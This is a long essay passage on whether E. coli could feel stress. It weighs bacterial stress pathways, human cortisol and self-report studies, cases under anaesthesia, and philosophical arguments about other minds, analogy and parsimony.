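Some theories hold that feeling depends on a system bringing its information together, so it matters whether these responses form one network or a collection of separate reflexes. Robinson and colleagues argue that they are separate. In many cases, they write, bacteria rely on simple two-step pathways, in which one protein detects a condition and passes a phosphate to a second, which then adjusts certain genes. *E. coli* has about thirty such pairs. Early systems biologists speculated that bacterial sensory systems might form an information-processing network, but later work found that most individual pathways operate independently, with no shared step at which the cell weighs one against another. The two-step pairs stay separate because each sensor passes phosphates much more readily to its own partner than to others. A sensor that passed them to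 the wrong partner would turn on genes for a problem the cell does not have.

Nesin and Chandrankunnel argue that bacterial signalling paths converge and diverge, much as they do in the brain. One regulator can control genes scattered around the chromosome, and several regulators can control the same gene. They also point to anti-sigma factors, proteins that restrain sigma factors until some condition releases them. But much of their evidence comes from other species. Their clearest example of a cell that needs two signals is the cholera bacterium, which starts its colony behaviour only when two different chemical messages arrive together. Their example of a sigma factor that responds to many stressors comes from *Bacillus subtilis*, and *E. coli* does not have it.

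In *E. coli*, hunger, cold, acid and salt all raise levels of the sigma factor RpoS, and the measurable result is cross-protection, in which exposure to one stress helps the cell survive others. Sigma factors also compete for a limited supply of RNA polymerase, so a surge in one leaves less for the genes that depend on the others. Tomasik compares sigma factors to broadcast signals that update many parts of the cell at once. The comparison fits the effects of RpoS, but a rise in RpoS doesn't indicate which stress caused it, and a gene downstream reacts in the same way whether the cell was starved or chilled.

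Chemotaxis provides the best evidence that *E. coli* really combines signals. A cell has about 10,000 chemoreceptors, according to Nesin and Chandrankunnel, and most of them are packed together in a lattice at one end of the cell. Receptors for different chemicals lie side by side and share the enzymes beneath them, so neighbours influence each other's activity. Howard Berg and Victor Sourjik, one of Robinson's co-authors, found in 2002 that a small change in the share of receptors bound to an attractant produced a percentage change in CheA activity about 35 times as large. The lattice also adds up conflicting signals. In a 1974 paper that put the word "decision" in quotation marks, Julius Adler and Wung-Wai Tso gave *E. coli* an attractant and a repellent together, and the cells moved towards or away from the mixture depending on which was stronger relative to their sensitivity to it.

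So the cell combines a lot of information about chemicals in one place within a fraction of a second, and sends its motors a single output, the amount of CheY that carries phosphate. It has no comparable place for combining the signals from unfolded proteins, which release sigma-32, and peroxide, which changes OxyR. These signals affect the rest of the cell more slowly, through shared supplies and regulators. For instance, a starving cell makes fewer flagella as RpoS builds up, which changes how it swims over tens of minutes.

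## Felt stress and the stress response in humans

Premise 1 of the five-step argument is that a stress response comes with felt stress. The only direct evidence for it comes from humans, because they can report how they feel during a stress response and *E. coli* cannot.

### From appraisal to cortisol

*Multimodal stress assessment*, by Ringgold, Burkhardt and colleagues, summarises the most widely accepted model of stress. In this model, someone about to give a speech to strangers first judges what the situation means for them, which psychologists call appraisal. This judgement sets off feelings and motives, which influence behaviour and two bodily systems.

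The sympathetic nervous system acts within seconds. Its nerves run to the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands, and to the core of the adrenal glands, which releases adrenaline into the blood. Heart rate and blood pressure rise, and so does the amount of the enzyme alpha-amylase in saliva, which researchers use as a convenient measure of this response.

The second system is slower because it works through a chain of hormones. *The Combined Dexamethasone/TSST Paradigm* (Andrews, D'Aguiar and Pruessner, 2012) describes the steps. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, releases corticotrophin-releasing hormone, which makes the pituitary gland just below it release ACTH. ACTH travels in the blood to the outer layer of the adrenal glands and makes them release cortisol, which helps the body meet the extra demand for energy. Cortisol typically peaks 20 to 30 minutes after the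 stressor begins and returns to its starting level within an hour. It also acts on the brain and pituitary to reduce its own production, much as new chaperones shut down the heat-shock response in *E. coli*.

The stress response can begin without a judgement. Blood loss, infection and low blood sugar can all raise cortisol in someone who doesn't know anything is wrong.

### Where the feeling might arise

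William James proposed in 1884 that an emotion is the perception of the body's own changes. On his account, people feel afraid because they perceive themselves trembling, rather than the reverse. Walter Cannon objected in 1927 that the internal organs react much the same way in fear, rage and fever, and too slowly to explain feelings that arise immediately. Later researchers, including Antonio Damasio and Bud Craig, kept James's emphasis on the body but gave more weight to the brain's continuous monitoring of it. Craig focused on the insula, a fold of the cortex that receives signals about heartbeat, temperature and pain.

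LeDoux (2015), in *Feelings*, gives the central role to working memory, the brain's capacity to hold information briefly while using it. In his view, fear arises when attention combines in working memory signals from the body, information about the threat and memories of what such threats mean. He compares this to making soup. Salt, garlic and water would exist even if nobody had ever made soup, and likewise the circuits that detect and respond to threats supply ingredients of fear without being fear circuits. He takes no position on how the contents of working memory become conscious.

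Jaak Panksepp thought that raw feelings arise below the cortex, in circuits that humans share with other mammals. Part of the evidence is that electrically stimulating one midbrain region makes animals freeze or flee, and has made human patients report sudden terror. Lisa Feldman Barrett thinks instead that the brain constructs an emotion from its predictions about the body and from concepts the person has learned.

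These researchers disagree about which brain regions matter and how much the body contributes. But they all explain human feeling by what the brain does, and none identifies it with a hormone in the blood. *E. coli* has no structure of the kind they describe. This counts against bacterial feeling only if all feeling requires what produces it in humans.

### How well hormones track what people report

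Researchers usually cause stress in the laboratory with the Trier Social Stress Test. In the version that Andrews and colleagues used, participants had ten minutes to prepare for a mock job interview. They then had five minutes, in front of a camera, to convince a panel of supposed behavioural experts that they were the best candidate. After that, they did mental arithmetic. Researchers collect saliva throughout the test and ask participants how stressed they feel.

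Andrews and Pruessner (2013), in *The Combined Propranolol/TSST Paradigm*, note that one would expect felt stress and stress hormones to rise together, since perceiving a threat starts the response. Campbell and Ehlert (2012), in *Acute psychosocial stress*, reviewed 358 studies that had used the TSST or a variation of it. Of these, 49 had asked participants about emotional stress and reported how the answers related to bodily measures. Cortisol correlated significantly with reported stress in only about a quarter of the 49.

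Later work has weakened this result but not overturned it. Man, Shao and colleagues reviewed 61 studies of healthy people in *Multi-systemic evaluation of biological and emotional responses to the Trier Social Stress Test* (2022). They found that cortisol and bad mood responded most sensitively to the test. Cortisol was related to some measures of mood, such as anxiety, but the evidence overall was mixed.

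Ringgold and colleagues tried to improve on earlier studies by using a questionnaire designed to measure stress caused by a task. They put 105 young adults through the test and, on a separate day, through a friendly version with warm, encouraging judges. The real test raised both cortisol and reported stress more than the friendly one did. Within the real test, though, the size of a person's cortisol rise correlated only weakly with the change in their reported stress:

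| Part of the questionnaire | Correlation with cortisol rise |
|---|---|
| Total score | 0.26 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.34 |
| Worry | 0.28 |
| Distress | 0.08 |
| Negative affect (bad mood) | 0.01 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures rose in perfect proportion, and 0 that they had no linear relationship. Squaring 0.26 gives about 0.07, so differences in cortisol account for roughly 7% of the differences in total reported stress. Distress and negative affect, the scales closest to felt stress as an unpleasant experience, show almost no relationship with cortisol. Heart rate correlated somewhat more strongly with reports, at 0.34 with distress during the arithmetic. Facial expressions did not reliably predict either the bodily measures or the reports.

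### Why the correlation may understate the link

These figures are weaker evidence against premise 1 than they seem. A correlation across people shows whether those with the largest hormonal response also report the most stress, but premise 1 requires only that the response and the feeling occur together. If everyone in a study had both, but in unrelated amounts, the correlation would be zero and premise 1 would still hold for all of them.

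Counting significant results is also a crude method. Suppose the true correlation is 0.26 in every study. A study with 30 participants would detect it at the usual significance threshold only about 28% of the time, which is close to the share Campbell and Ehlert found. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 114 participants. So their review is compatible with a small, real relationship that most of the studies were too small to find.

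Measuring felt stress and cortisol at the same moment can also hide a link between them, because they change at different times. *The effect of cognitive reappraisal and early-life maternal care on neuroendocrine stress* reports an experiment in which people's stress ratings rose before the test began and were already falling after it, while their cortisol was still rising. Andrews and colleagues found that stress ratings peaked at about the same time as heart rate, blood pressure and alpha-amylase. They suggest that people can notice a pounding heart but have no known way of perceiving a change in cortisol.

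Errors of measurement weaken the correlation further. One person's seven out of ten may be another's four, and cortisol varies with sex, posture and time of day. Statisticians express the effect as

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

where reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not error. If the reliabilities were 0.5 for the cortisol rise and 0.7 for the questionnaire, a true correlation of 0.44 would appear as 0.26. These reliabilities are only illustrative, but they show how a moderate link could look like a weak one.

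### Feeling without the usual response

Experiments that change either felt stress or the bodily response, but not both, are more informative. *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm*, a review of research using the test, describes several studies in which participants had social support. In most of them, support reduced the bodily response but reported stress stayed high. *Acute stress impairs attentional control and emotional processing in social anxiety* compared groups of 40 people. Those who took the test reported more stress immediately afterwards than the control group, but the two groups did not differ in cortisol or alpha-amylase.

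Drugs can separate felt stress from cortisol more cleanly. Andrews and colleagues gave 15 men dexamethasone the night before the test and another 15 a placebo. Dexamethasone is a synthetic hormone that stops the pituitary releasing ACTH, which signals the adrenal glands to make cortisol. Cortisol in the dexamethasone group stayed at or below the lowest level the researchers could detect. These men still reported more stress as the test approached and during it, perhaps slightly more than the placebo group. But their hearts also beat faster, by about ten beats a minute, so the sympathetic nervous system might have produced the feeling.

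In *Suppressing the endocrine and autonomic stress systems*, Ali, Nitschke and Cooperman (2017) addressed that possibility by adding propranolol, which blocks many of adrenaline's effects, including those on the heart. The 22 people who took both drugs showed no rise in cortisol, alpha-amylase or heart rate, but they reported as large a rise in stress as the 24 people who took placebos. Groups this small would reliably reveal only a large difference, and the drugs don't block some bodily changes, such as tense muscles and faster breathing. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people feel stressed because they sense cortisol or a racing heart.

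None of this refutes premise 1, which concerns inferring the feeling from the response, not the reverse. But it does suggest that the two usually occur together because appraisal in the brain causes both. If so, the hormones are a sign of felt stress only in creatures that have something like that appraisal.

### Response without feeling

The best-known cases of a stress response in an unconscious human occur during surgery. Selye had already pointed to deep anaesthesia, and the mechanism is now fairly clear. In *The cortisol stress response induced by surgery*, Prete, Yan and colleagues (2018) explain that nerve signals from the wound stimulate the hypothalamus, which starts the usual hormonal chain that releases cortisol. They pooled 71 studies with 2,953 patients. On the day of surgery, patients produced about four times as much cortisol as healthy, unstressed people for moderately invasive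 operations, and about 3.5 times as much for highly invasive ones. Minor operations caused no cortisol peak during surgery.

These totals include hours when the patients were awake. After moderately invasive operations, cortisol peaked around the time doctors removed the breathing tube, and after highly invasive ones it peaked 6 to 18 hours later. Some patients in the pooled studies had only regional anaesthesia, which numbs part of the body but leaves the person conscious. The whole-day totals therefore don't show how much of the response occurred without feeling.

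Epidurals, which block nerve signals near the spinal cord, allow a better comparison because anaesthetists sometimes add one to general anaesthesia. *Combined General/Epidural Anesthesia vs. General Anesthesia on Postoperative Cytokines* pools seven studies that measured cortisol at the end of surgery. Patients with the added epidural had much lower levels, by 1.94 standard deviations, but the studies varied so widely that the review rates this evidence as low in quality. If the effect is real, signals from the wound raised cortisol in the other patients while they were unconscious.

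Anaesthetised patients may feel something and then forget it. Anaesthetists can test for awareness by using a cuff to keep the muscle relaxant out of one forearm, so that a patient who is aware can squeeze a hand on command. In 2017 Robert Sanders and colleagues reported that 12 of 260 patients did so shortly after doctors inserted the breathing tube, and none of the patients they later interviewed remembered the operation. Amnesia can therefore hide awareness, though most patients showed no sign of being aware.

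This reply is less plausible for brain-dead patients. In 1985 Randall Wetzel and colleagues reported that blood pressure and heart rate rose when surgeons cut into brain-dead organ donors. The signals can pass through the spinal cord and the adrenal glands without a working brain. Unless the standard medical view of brain death is badly wrong, this part of the stress response can occur when the person feels nothing.

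LeDoux cites experiments on people who are fully awake. Experimenters flash a threatening picture for a few hundredths of a second, then cover it with another image so that the viewer doesn't consciously see the threat. The amygdala and the body still respond, but according to LeDoux the viewers report no particular feeling. He concludes that amygdala activity does not show that someone is afraid. In his view, only organisms that can be conscious of their own brain's activities can feel fear.

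His critics have two good replies. The first is that people can feel something even when they fail to see a threat. In 1994 Arne Öhman and Joaquim Soares showed hidden pictures of snakes and spiders to people who feared them. The viewers' skin conductance, a measure of sweating, went up, and they also rated themselves as more aroused and less comfortable. Perhaps other viewers have faint feelings that experimenters don't detect with their questions.

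In the second reply, published in 2018, Michael Fanselow and Zachary Pennington argued that a single fear system produces both the defensive behaviour and the feeling, and that a verbal report is one more response, with errors of its own. They saw no reason to treat what people say as decisive and all other evidence about them as secondary.

These replies make the experiments with unseen pictures inconclusive, but they explain the surgical cases much less well. Overall, the evidence supports only the weaker form of premise 1. In awake people facing a threat they recognise, the stress response often comes with felt stress, but it does not guarantee felt stress, even in a species that certainly has such feelings.

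### Stress inside human cells

Hormones, hearts and amygdalae have little in common with anything in *E. coli*. LeDoux makes a closer comparison, pointing out that the bacteria in a person's lower intestine also have to detect danger, take in nutrients and balance their fluids. The human cells that line the intestine face many of the same problems and solve some of them with related proteins.

When a human cell overheats, its proteins unfold, and a chaperone called HSP70 helps them refold. HSP70 and the *E. coli* chaperone DnaK descend from the same ancestral protein. In 1985 Clayton Hunt and Richard Morimoto found that 47% of the two proteins' amino acids match, even though humans and bacteria last shared an ancestor billions of years ago.

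The control circuit is similar too. Chaperones normally keep a protein called HSF1 inactive. When the chaperones bind to unfolded proteins instead, HSF1 molecules join in groups of three and turn on the heat-shock genes. Once the cell has made enough new HSP70, HSF1 becomes inactive again. *E. coli* regulates sigma-32 through the same kind of feedback, but HSF1 and sigma-32 are unrelated, so this arrangement seems to have evolved more than once.

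Human cells also respond to peroxide. A protein called KEAP1 normally marks another, NRF2, for destruction. Peroxide reacts with sulphur-containing parts of KEAP1, much as it does with OxyR in *E. coli*, and NRF2 then survives long enough to turn on protective genes. The two species therefore share some of the working parts, while the switches that control them often have separate origins:

| Job in the cell | *E. coli* | Human cell | Homologous? |
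|---|---|---|---|
| Refolding damaged proteins | DnaK | HSP70 | Yes |
| Assisting that chaperone | DnaJ | HSP40 | Yes |
| Turning on heat-shock genes | Sigma-32 | HSF1 | No |
| Detecting peroxide | OxyR | KEAP1 | No |
| Reversing certain bonds that peroxide causes | Glutaredoxin | Glutaredoxin | Yes |
| Forming filaments on single-stranded DNA | RecA | RAD51 | Yes |

People don't report feeling these responses, but that doesn't prove the responses are unfelt. Nobody reports a rise in cortisol either, because ordinary people have no name for the sensation, if there is one. And someone with a high fever, whose cells may well be making extra HSP70, feels terrible. The useful cases are those where the cells respond but the person has no unpleasant feeling that the response could explain.

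A person's cells can respond to stress without the person feeling it. Ultraviolet light damages DNA in a sunbather's skin cells within seconds, and the cells start repairing it while the person still feels fine. Sunburn begins to hurt hours later, when inflammation affects nerve endings in the skin. A transplanted kidney spends hours on ice, and its cells come under severe oxidative stress when blood flows through them again. Surgeons do not reconnect the kidney's nerves, so the recipient has no direct way to feel what is happening in it. During a fever, a person feels ill largely because immune signals act on the brain, but human cells make HSP70 at 42 °C even in a laboratory dish, where there is no brain.

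These cases show that a cell's stress response, even one that uses proteins homologous to those in *E. coli*, is not enough to make a person feel stressed. In every case where scientists have traced the feeling, it also involves signals reaching the brain.

People's reports don't show that a skin cell itself feels nothing. A person can report only what reaches the parts of the brain that control speech, and a feeling confined to one skin cell would not reach them. Even within one brain, what a person says can leave out information that another part of the brain is using. LeDoux describes studying, with Michael Gazzaniga, a patient whose surgeons had cut the connections between the two halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. The researchers showed a snow scene to the right half and a chicken claw to the left, which controls speech. The patient's left hand, which the right half controls, chose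 a picture of a shovel. When asked why, he explained that you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed. His answer didn't mention the snow, and it could not by itself settle whether his right hemisphere had experienced seeing it.

CBC's supporters, who believe that every cell is sentient, would therefore expect people to be unaware of their cells' distress. Their belief is compatible with the human evidence, but for the same reason human reports cannot support it. Those reports connect felt stress with events in a brain, while the human response most like that of *E. coli* takes place inside cells, and people cannot report whether those cells feel anything.

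## Arguing from our own case to a bacterium's

Nobody observes another person's feelings directly, yet few doubt that a stranger who trembles before a speech is nervous. One traditional justification is the argument from analogy, which reasons from a person's own case to others who look and act similarly. The five-step argument about *E. coli* reasons the same way, but from humans to an organism much less like them.

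John Stuart Mill published the best-known version of this argument in 1865. He observed that when something happened to his body, he regularly had a feeling and then behaved in a certain way. In other people he could see only the bodily event and the behavior. Since these went together as regularly in others as in himself, he inferred that a feeling came between them there too. He compared this with Newton's reasoning about gravity. Newton only had to show that the force that pulls down an apple would also hold the planets in their orbits, without ruling out every other force that might.

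The encyclopedia article *Other Minds* illustrates reasoning from our own case with toothache. A person knows from experience that a decayed tooth hurts and that the pain makes them groan and hold their jaw. When they see someone else with a decayed tooth do the same, they conclude that the other person is in pain too. The article also gives the usual objection, which is that each of us has observed the link between tooth decay and pain only in ourselves, and it would be well supported only if someone had observed it in many people.

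Having had a thousand toothaches doesn't strengthen an argument from one's own case, because they all happened to the same person. Elliott Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, compares this kind of argument to drawing balls from one urn to find out what is in another. He argues that the number of draws matters less than how the urns are related. If they are independent, a thousand green balls from the first are no evidence about the second, but if one process filled both, a single ball may be informative. So a person can reasonably infer from their own navel that other people have navels, but not from their own purple bow tie that other people own one.

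The objection that we can't generalize from a single case assumes that facts about one mind are no evidence about another. This is false for two humans, who inherit nearly the same genes and grow nearly the same brains. Humans and *E. coli* also share an ancestor, but it is much less clear whether they are related closely enough for human feeling to be evidence about feeling in the bacterium.

### Which likenesses matter

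Mill relied on likeness in body and in behaviour. Other humans resemble us closely in both, and *E. coli* only slightly. The last column of the table shows whether a feature can occur in an unconscious person, for instance one under deep anaesthesia.

| Feature | Another human | *E. coli* | Can it occur in an unconscious person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes chaperones when proteins unfold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
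| Uses changes in membrane voltage and calcium | Yes | Yes | Yes, in every heartbeat |
| Moves away from something harmful | Yes | Yes | Yes, by spinal reflex |
| Releases cortisol | Yes | No | Yes |
| Has brain regions that exchange information widely | Yes | No | Much less than when awake |
| Answers questions about its feelings | Yes | No | No |

The score itself means little, because anyone can lengthen either list with trivial items, such as the fact that humans and *E. coli* both contain iron. A likeness is relevant only if there is reason to think it is related to feeling, and the best way to find out is to see what changes in humans when feeling comes and goes. By that standard, the features *E. coli* shares with us are poor evidence that it feels, since all of them can occur in people who seem to feel nothing. So can cortisol, which makes its absence from *E. coli* poor evidence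 against feeling. The features that do fade with consciousness are present in other humans but not in bacteria.

Like people's reports, this comparison can't rule out feelings in individual cells. It could also miss creatures that produce feeling in a way humans don't. For that reason, CBC's supporters object to theories of consciousness built around humans. Robinson and colleagues concede that the objection has some validity, but they answer that the human case has to remain a reference point, because without human experience nobody would have any direct knowledge of what sentience is. They suggest looking in other organisms for features that accompany the most basic human experiences, not only those that accompany self-awareness or abstract thought.

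### Washburn's search for a test

The American psychologist Margaret Floy Washburn looked for a test of this kind in *The Animal Mind*. She concluded that failing an objective test never proves that an animal has no mind. *Excerpts from Washburn's The Evidence of Mind* (Washburn, 2023) reprints the relevant pages of the 1917 edition.

Washburn first argued that reactions alone can't show whether an organism is conscious. A person can notice something without visibly responding, so a lack of reaction doesn't rule out consciousness. Reacting doesn't prove it either, since a ball reacts to the floor by bouncing. Unlike the ball, a swimming microbe that hits an obstacle darts back using its own stored energy, but Washburn didn't count this as evidence of consciousness, because gunpowder also releases far more energy than the match supplies.

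Choice is no better as evidence of mind. When silver nitrate and hydrochloric acid are mixed, the silver and chlorine combine into a white solid, silver chloride, and leave the other ingredients behind. Washburn remarked that the atoms find each other by an unerring "instinct". If selecting one thing over another were evidence of mind, this reaction would be evidence of mind too. She applied the same reasoning to behaviour that serves an animal's welfare, since searching for food consists of many such selections. Her argument also applies to an *E. coli* cell that swims towards sugar and away from acid.

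She then considered whether uniform behaviour counts against consciousness. Human digestion and circulation are regular and unconscious, and a practised action tends to become more uniform as it becomes less conscious. But closer study often reveals variation in behaviour that had looked mechanical. Variation isn't evidence of mind either, because any complicated machine is irregular. *E. coli* illustrates both points. Genetically identical cells in the same liquid tumble at different rates, and Robinson and colleagues trace such differences to chance variation in the amounts of certain proteins.

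Most of her contemporaries favoured learning as the test of mind. The physiologist Jacques Loeb held that an animal has a mind if it can learn to associate one stimulus with another, and he wrote as if animals that could not learn had no mind. George Romanes, an earlier pioneer of the field, more cautiously held that an animal that doesn't learn might still be conscious, though its behaviour would give no evidence of it.

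Washburn objected that many things change with experience. The wood of a violin responds differently to the strings after ten years of playing, and a steel rail may snap after trains have pounded it for long enough. She added the example of a blacksmith's apprentice in case someone replied that only living things count. The apprentice learns what to do in a lesson or two, but his muscles take months to become strong enough to do it well, and consciousness plays no part in their growth.

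She thought only very rapid learning required consciousness. Her example was a man locked in a room who finds the combination that opens the door. If he is locked in again and opens it at once, he must remember what he did. But this standard is too strict to mark where minds begin. Dogs and cats solved similar puzzles so slowly that she saw no good experimental evidence that they had ideas, yet their nervous systems are so much like ours that they probably have some consciousness. Her colleague Robert Yerkes pointed out that learning speed is a matter of degree. He suggested that a crayfish might need a hundred experiences to learn the same type of reaction, a frog twenty, a dog five and a human one.

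Likeness of structure also comes in degrees, and Washburn thought nobody could say how much is enough to infer consciousness. She was sure of consciousness in humans and thought it beyond reasonable doubt in animals that are built like us and learn quickly. Below them, for all anyone knew, it might continue in simpler and simpler forms down to the lowest living things. This sometimes helps defenders of bacterial feeling, but it establishes only a possibility. The two ends of a range can differ even when nobody can draw a line between them, as day and night do.

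The naturalist J. Arthur Thomson resisted Washburn's comparisons in his Gifford lecture, *Lecture 6. Animal Behaviour*. After attributing as much as possible to processes like those in violins and exercised muscles, he still thought something new appears in the behaviour of even an amoeba, though he admitted he couldn't say exactly what. He also wrote that "there is no litmus paper for mentality", which is close to Washburn's conclusion.

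### What a simple mind could contain

Washburn went on to ask what an amoeba would experience if it experienced anything. An amoeba is a single cell, but it is much larger than *E. coli* and more closely related to humans. She assumed that if an animal reacts the same way to two things, there is no reason to suppose it experiences them as different.

In Washburn's account, an amoeba recoils from every kind of strong stimulation except food. It might therefore have one kind of sensation for food, something between smell and taste, and only three or four kinds altogether. It might also feel a dim form of pleasantness and unpleasantness, because it reaches towards mild stimuli and checks its movement where a strong one touches it. But human unpleasantness comes with changes in breathing, circulation and muscles, none of which an amoeba has, and Washburn thought we can hardly imagine unpleasantness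 without them.

It would also have no memory images. Past events can affect what it does next, as when it gets used to unfamiliar water, but she found no evidence that it revives an experience whose effects have died away. Herbert Jennings saw a large amoeba recapture a smaller one that had escaped, but she thought the recent contact might simply have left the larger one more excitable. Without revived experiences, an amoeba could not imagine, reason or have a sense of being the same individual over time. Its consciousness might come in separate "flashes", each as if nothing existed before or after it. The amoeba would also have no focus of attention, since a mind containing one simple thing has nothing to leave in the background.

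The same method suggests that any experience *E. coli* has would be even simpler. All the chemicals that the cell detects affect its swimming through the same signal, CheY, so we can infer at most one dimension of experience from chemotaxis, ranging from better to worse. Heat, peroxide and broken DNA switch on different genes, so under Washburn's assumption the cell could have a few more kinds of sensation. The methyl groups that record past concentrations are traces that remain in place rather than revived experiences.

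Even if *E. coli* felt something, then, the feeling would have little in common with what people usually mean by stress. In Ringgold and colleagues' speech test, the reports that best matched people's cortisol were about worry and how they judged themselves. Worry requires some idea of what might happen next. A bacterium might still feel a moment of unpleasantness, without dreading it beforehand or remembering it afterwards. The method can't show that even this occurs, because it assumes from the start that the creature has experiences.

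### Three rules for going beyond humans

No single test settles whether a bacterium feels stress, so much depends on what we assume. Morgan's canon, a rule the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894, forbids explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. One of his examples was his dog, which learned to open a gate after happening to lift the latch with its head. Accident and practice were enough to explain the skill, though an onlooker might have thought the dog understood latches.

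Most people now read Morgan's canon as a preference for simple explanations, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Roger Thomas's *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* calls this a misrepresentation that began early, and lists Washburn among those responsible. Morgan warned that a simple explanation need not be true. According to Sober, Morgan thought the simplest assumption about animals was that they are just like us, and he meant the canon to counteract that assumption.

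The canon clearly weighs against attributing feeling to *E. coli*, because methyl groups and phosphates explain how the cell steers. Sober points out, though, that one can err either by attributing a mental state that isn't there or by missing one that is. The canon makes the first error rarer and the opposite rule would make the second rarer, but this doesn't show which rule is more likely to give the right answer.

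Morgan had a further argument, which Clatterbuck and Sober think other philosophers have dismissed too quickly (*Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, 2025). He assumed that an organism with a higher faculty must also have a lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty already accounts for everything an animal does, the higher one would have brought no advantage and so would not have evolved. Sensing without feeling seems to account for what *E. coli* does, which suggests that feeling did not evolve there. This argument works only if feeling is an addition to sensing. If some kinds of sensing are felt from the start, feeling would not have needed to bring an advantage of its own.

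Sober's own rule comes from the way biologists reconstruct family trees, preferring the tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes. Suppose that humans and chimpanzees both wince when hurt, that pain causes the human wince, and that some unfelt mechanism could also have produced it. Suppose too that their distant ancestors had neither mechanism. If chimpanzees also wince because of pain, one change is enough to explain both species' winces. If they wince because of the unfelt mechanism, two mechanisms had to evolve. Parsimony therefore favours the human-like explanation in this case. Sober credits the argument to the primatologist Frans de Waal.

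The argument works only if the two species inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor. For example, the fact that some ants capture and exploit other ants gives no reason to think that they have the motives of human slave-owners, because the behaviours evolved separately. The argument also fails if the two species are known to produce the behaviour by different physical means, since both hypotheses then involve a change of mechanism. Sober notes that neither hypothesis is simpler if the ancestor already had the mechanism that works without feeling.

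*E. coli* doesn't meet these conditions. Its heat-shock response uses chaperones homologous to ours, but as far as anyone can tell, felt stress isn't what makes human cells produce the chaperone HSP70, since they do so even in a laboratory dish. So the shared response gives us no reason to attribute a feeling to the bacterium. Pain does make humans avoid harmful things, but the bacterium's way of avoiding them isn't homologous to ours. Bacterial flagella evolved separately from nerves and muscles, and even from the tail of a human sperm, which biologists also call a flagellum. Sober's rule therefore supports neither the claim that *E. coli* feels stress nor the claim that it doesn't.

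Distance weakens the inference too. In Sober's analysis, each branch of the tree has a number that measures how strongly a trait at one end predicts the trait at the other. Multiplying the numbers along the path between two species gives the correlation between them. Suppose that the correlation falls by 1% for every ten million years along the path. This rate is invented, and the dates are rough:

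| Compared with humans | Common ancestor lived | Total length of path | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 7 million years ago | 14 million years | 0.99 |
| Octopus | 600 million years ago | 1.2 billion years | 0.30 |
| *E. coli* | 4 billion years ago | 8 billion years | 0.0003 |

Some traits change much more slowly than others. Nearly half the amino acids in the human chaperone HSP70 still match those in DnaK, its E. coli counterpart. Someone who thinks sentience is as old and as stable as these chaperones would choose a slower rate of change for it. They would need a reason to believe this without assuming bacteria are sentient.

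The philosopher Michael Tye reverses Morgan's default, which is in effect to deny that an animal has a conscious state unless there is good reason to attribute one. Tye's 2017 book on animal consciousness, *Tense Bees and Shell-Shocked Crabs*, borrows Newton's rule that effects of the same kind should, as far as possible, have causes of the same kind. If an animal does what we do, and a conscious state causes it in us, we should prefer the view that the same state causes it in the animal, unless we learn something that undermines the inference. Colin Klein's review of the book, published under the same title, calls this the obvious counterpart of Morgan's canon.

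Tye accepts consciousness in bees and crabs but not in protozoa, single-celled organisms such as amoebae. According to Klein, Tye excludes protozoa because they have no nervous system and are not complex enough to behave flexibly. The same reasoning would exclude *E. coli*. Klein doubts that the exclusion is secure, because people say much the same about insects, and Tye thinks they are wrong. Klein argues that without a theory of what consciousness requires, it is unclear which similarities matter and what should count as undermining them.

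The rule that like effects have like causes may not favour bacterial feeling, even if it has no exceptions. Human behaviour has unfelt causes as well as felt ones. When someone touches a hot pan, a spinal reflex begins to pull the hand away before the burn hurts. A bacterium's retreat from acid resembles this reflex at least as much as it resembles a person's decision to leave a smoky room. The closest human match to the heat-shock response in *E. coli* is the heat-shock response in a human cell. Unfolded proteins cause both, so the rule supports inferring unfolded proteins, not a feeling, as the cause in *E. coli*.

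### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. Let *F* be the claim that *E. coli* feels stress and *D* the discovery that it has a stress response. Then

P(*F* given *D*) / P(not *F* given *D*) = [P(*F*) / P(not *F*)] × [P(*D* given *F*) / P(*D* given not *F*)]

The first fraction on the right gives the odds before the discovery. The second, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the discovery is if *E. coli* feels stress than if it does not.

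Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts with a 1% probability that E. coli feels stress, or odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that a bacterium that felt stress would have a 99.75% chance of having a heat-shock response, and one that felt nothing would have a 95% chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.9975/0.95, or 1.05. The odds become 1.05 to 99, and the probability rises from 1% to about 1.05%.

A different discovery might have a 50% chance of being made if the bacterium feels stress and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The ratio of these chances is 10, so the odds become 10 to 99 and the probability rises to about 9.2%. Two independent discoveries of this kind would raise it to just over 50%, while it would take 95 independent discoveries with a ratio of 1.05 to do the same. Researchers who propose markers of sentience are looking for features with high ratios.

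The ratio for a stress response is close to 1 because of natural selection. Cells that can't deal with unfolded proteins leave fewer descendants whether or not they feel anything, so one should expect surviving bacteria to have a heat-shock response in either case. The same goes for pumping out toxins, repairing DNA and swimming away from acid. A long list of such responses adds little, and its items are not independent, since anyone who knows that *E. coli* has survived for millions of years in mammalian guts would already expect most of them.

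A bacterium's response is strong evidence of feeling only if a cell without feeling would be unlikely to manage it. Nobody has found a step in heat shock or chemotaxis that seems to need feeling. Feeling may still have evolved as a way of producing the response, but that possibility alone doesn't make the response stronger evidence.

The same reasoning applies to avoidance in humans, since selection also favours people who avoid injury. But we have other evidence that people feel. They have brains like ours, inherited from common ancestors, and they describe feelings in detail, often ones that we recognise but had never put into words.

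A ratio near 1 doesn't count against bacterial feeling. It leaves people roughly where they started:

| Probability at the start | After evidence with a ratio of 1.05 | After evidence with a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.05% | 9.2% |
| 90% | 90.4% | 98.9% |

Someone who already accepts that all cells are sentient can learn everything microbiologists know about heat shock and remain 90% confident that E. coli feels stress, while a sceptic remains at 1%. Their disagreement comes from their prior beliefs about the nature of feeling, so more experiments on chaperones are unlikely to resolve it.

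### Whether a full mechanism leaves room for feeling

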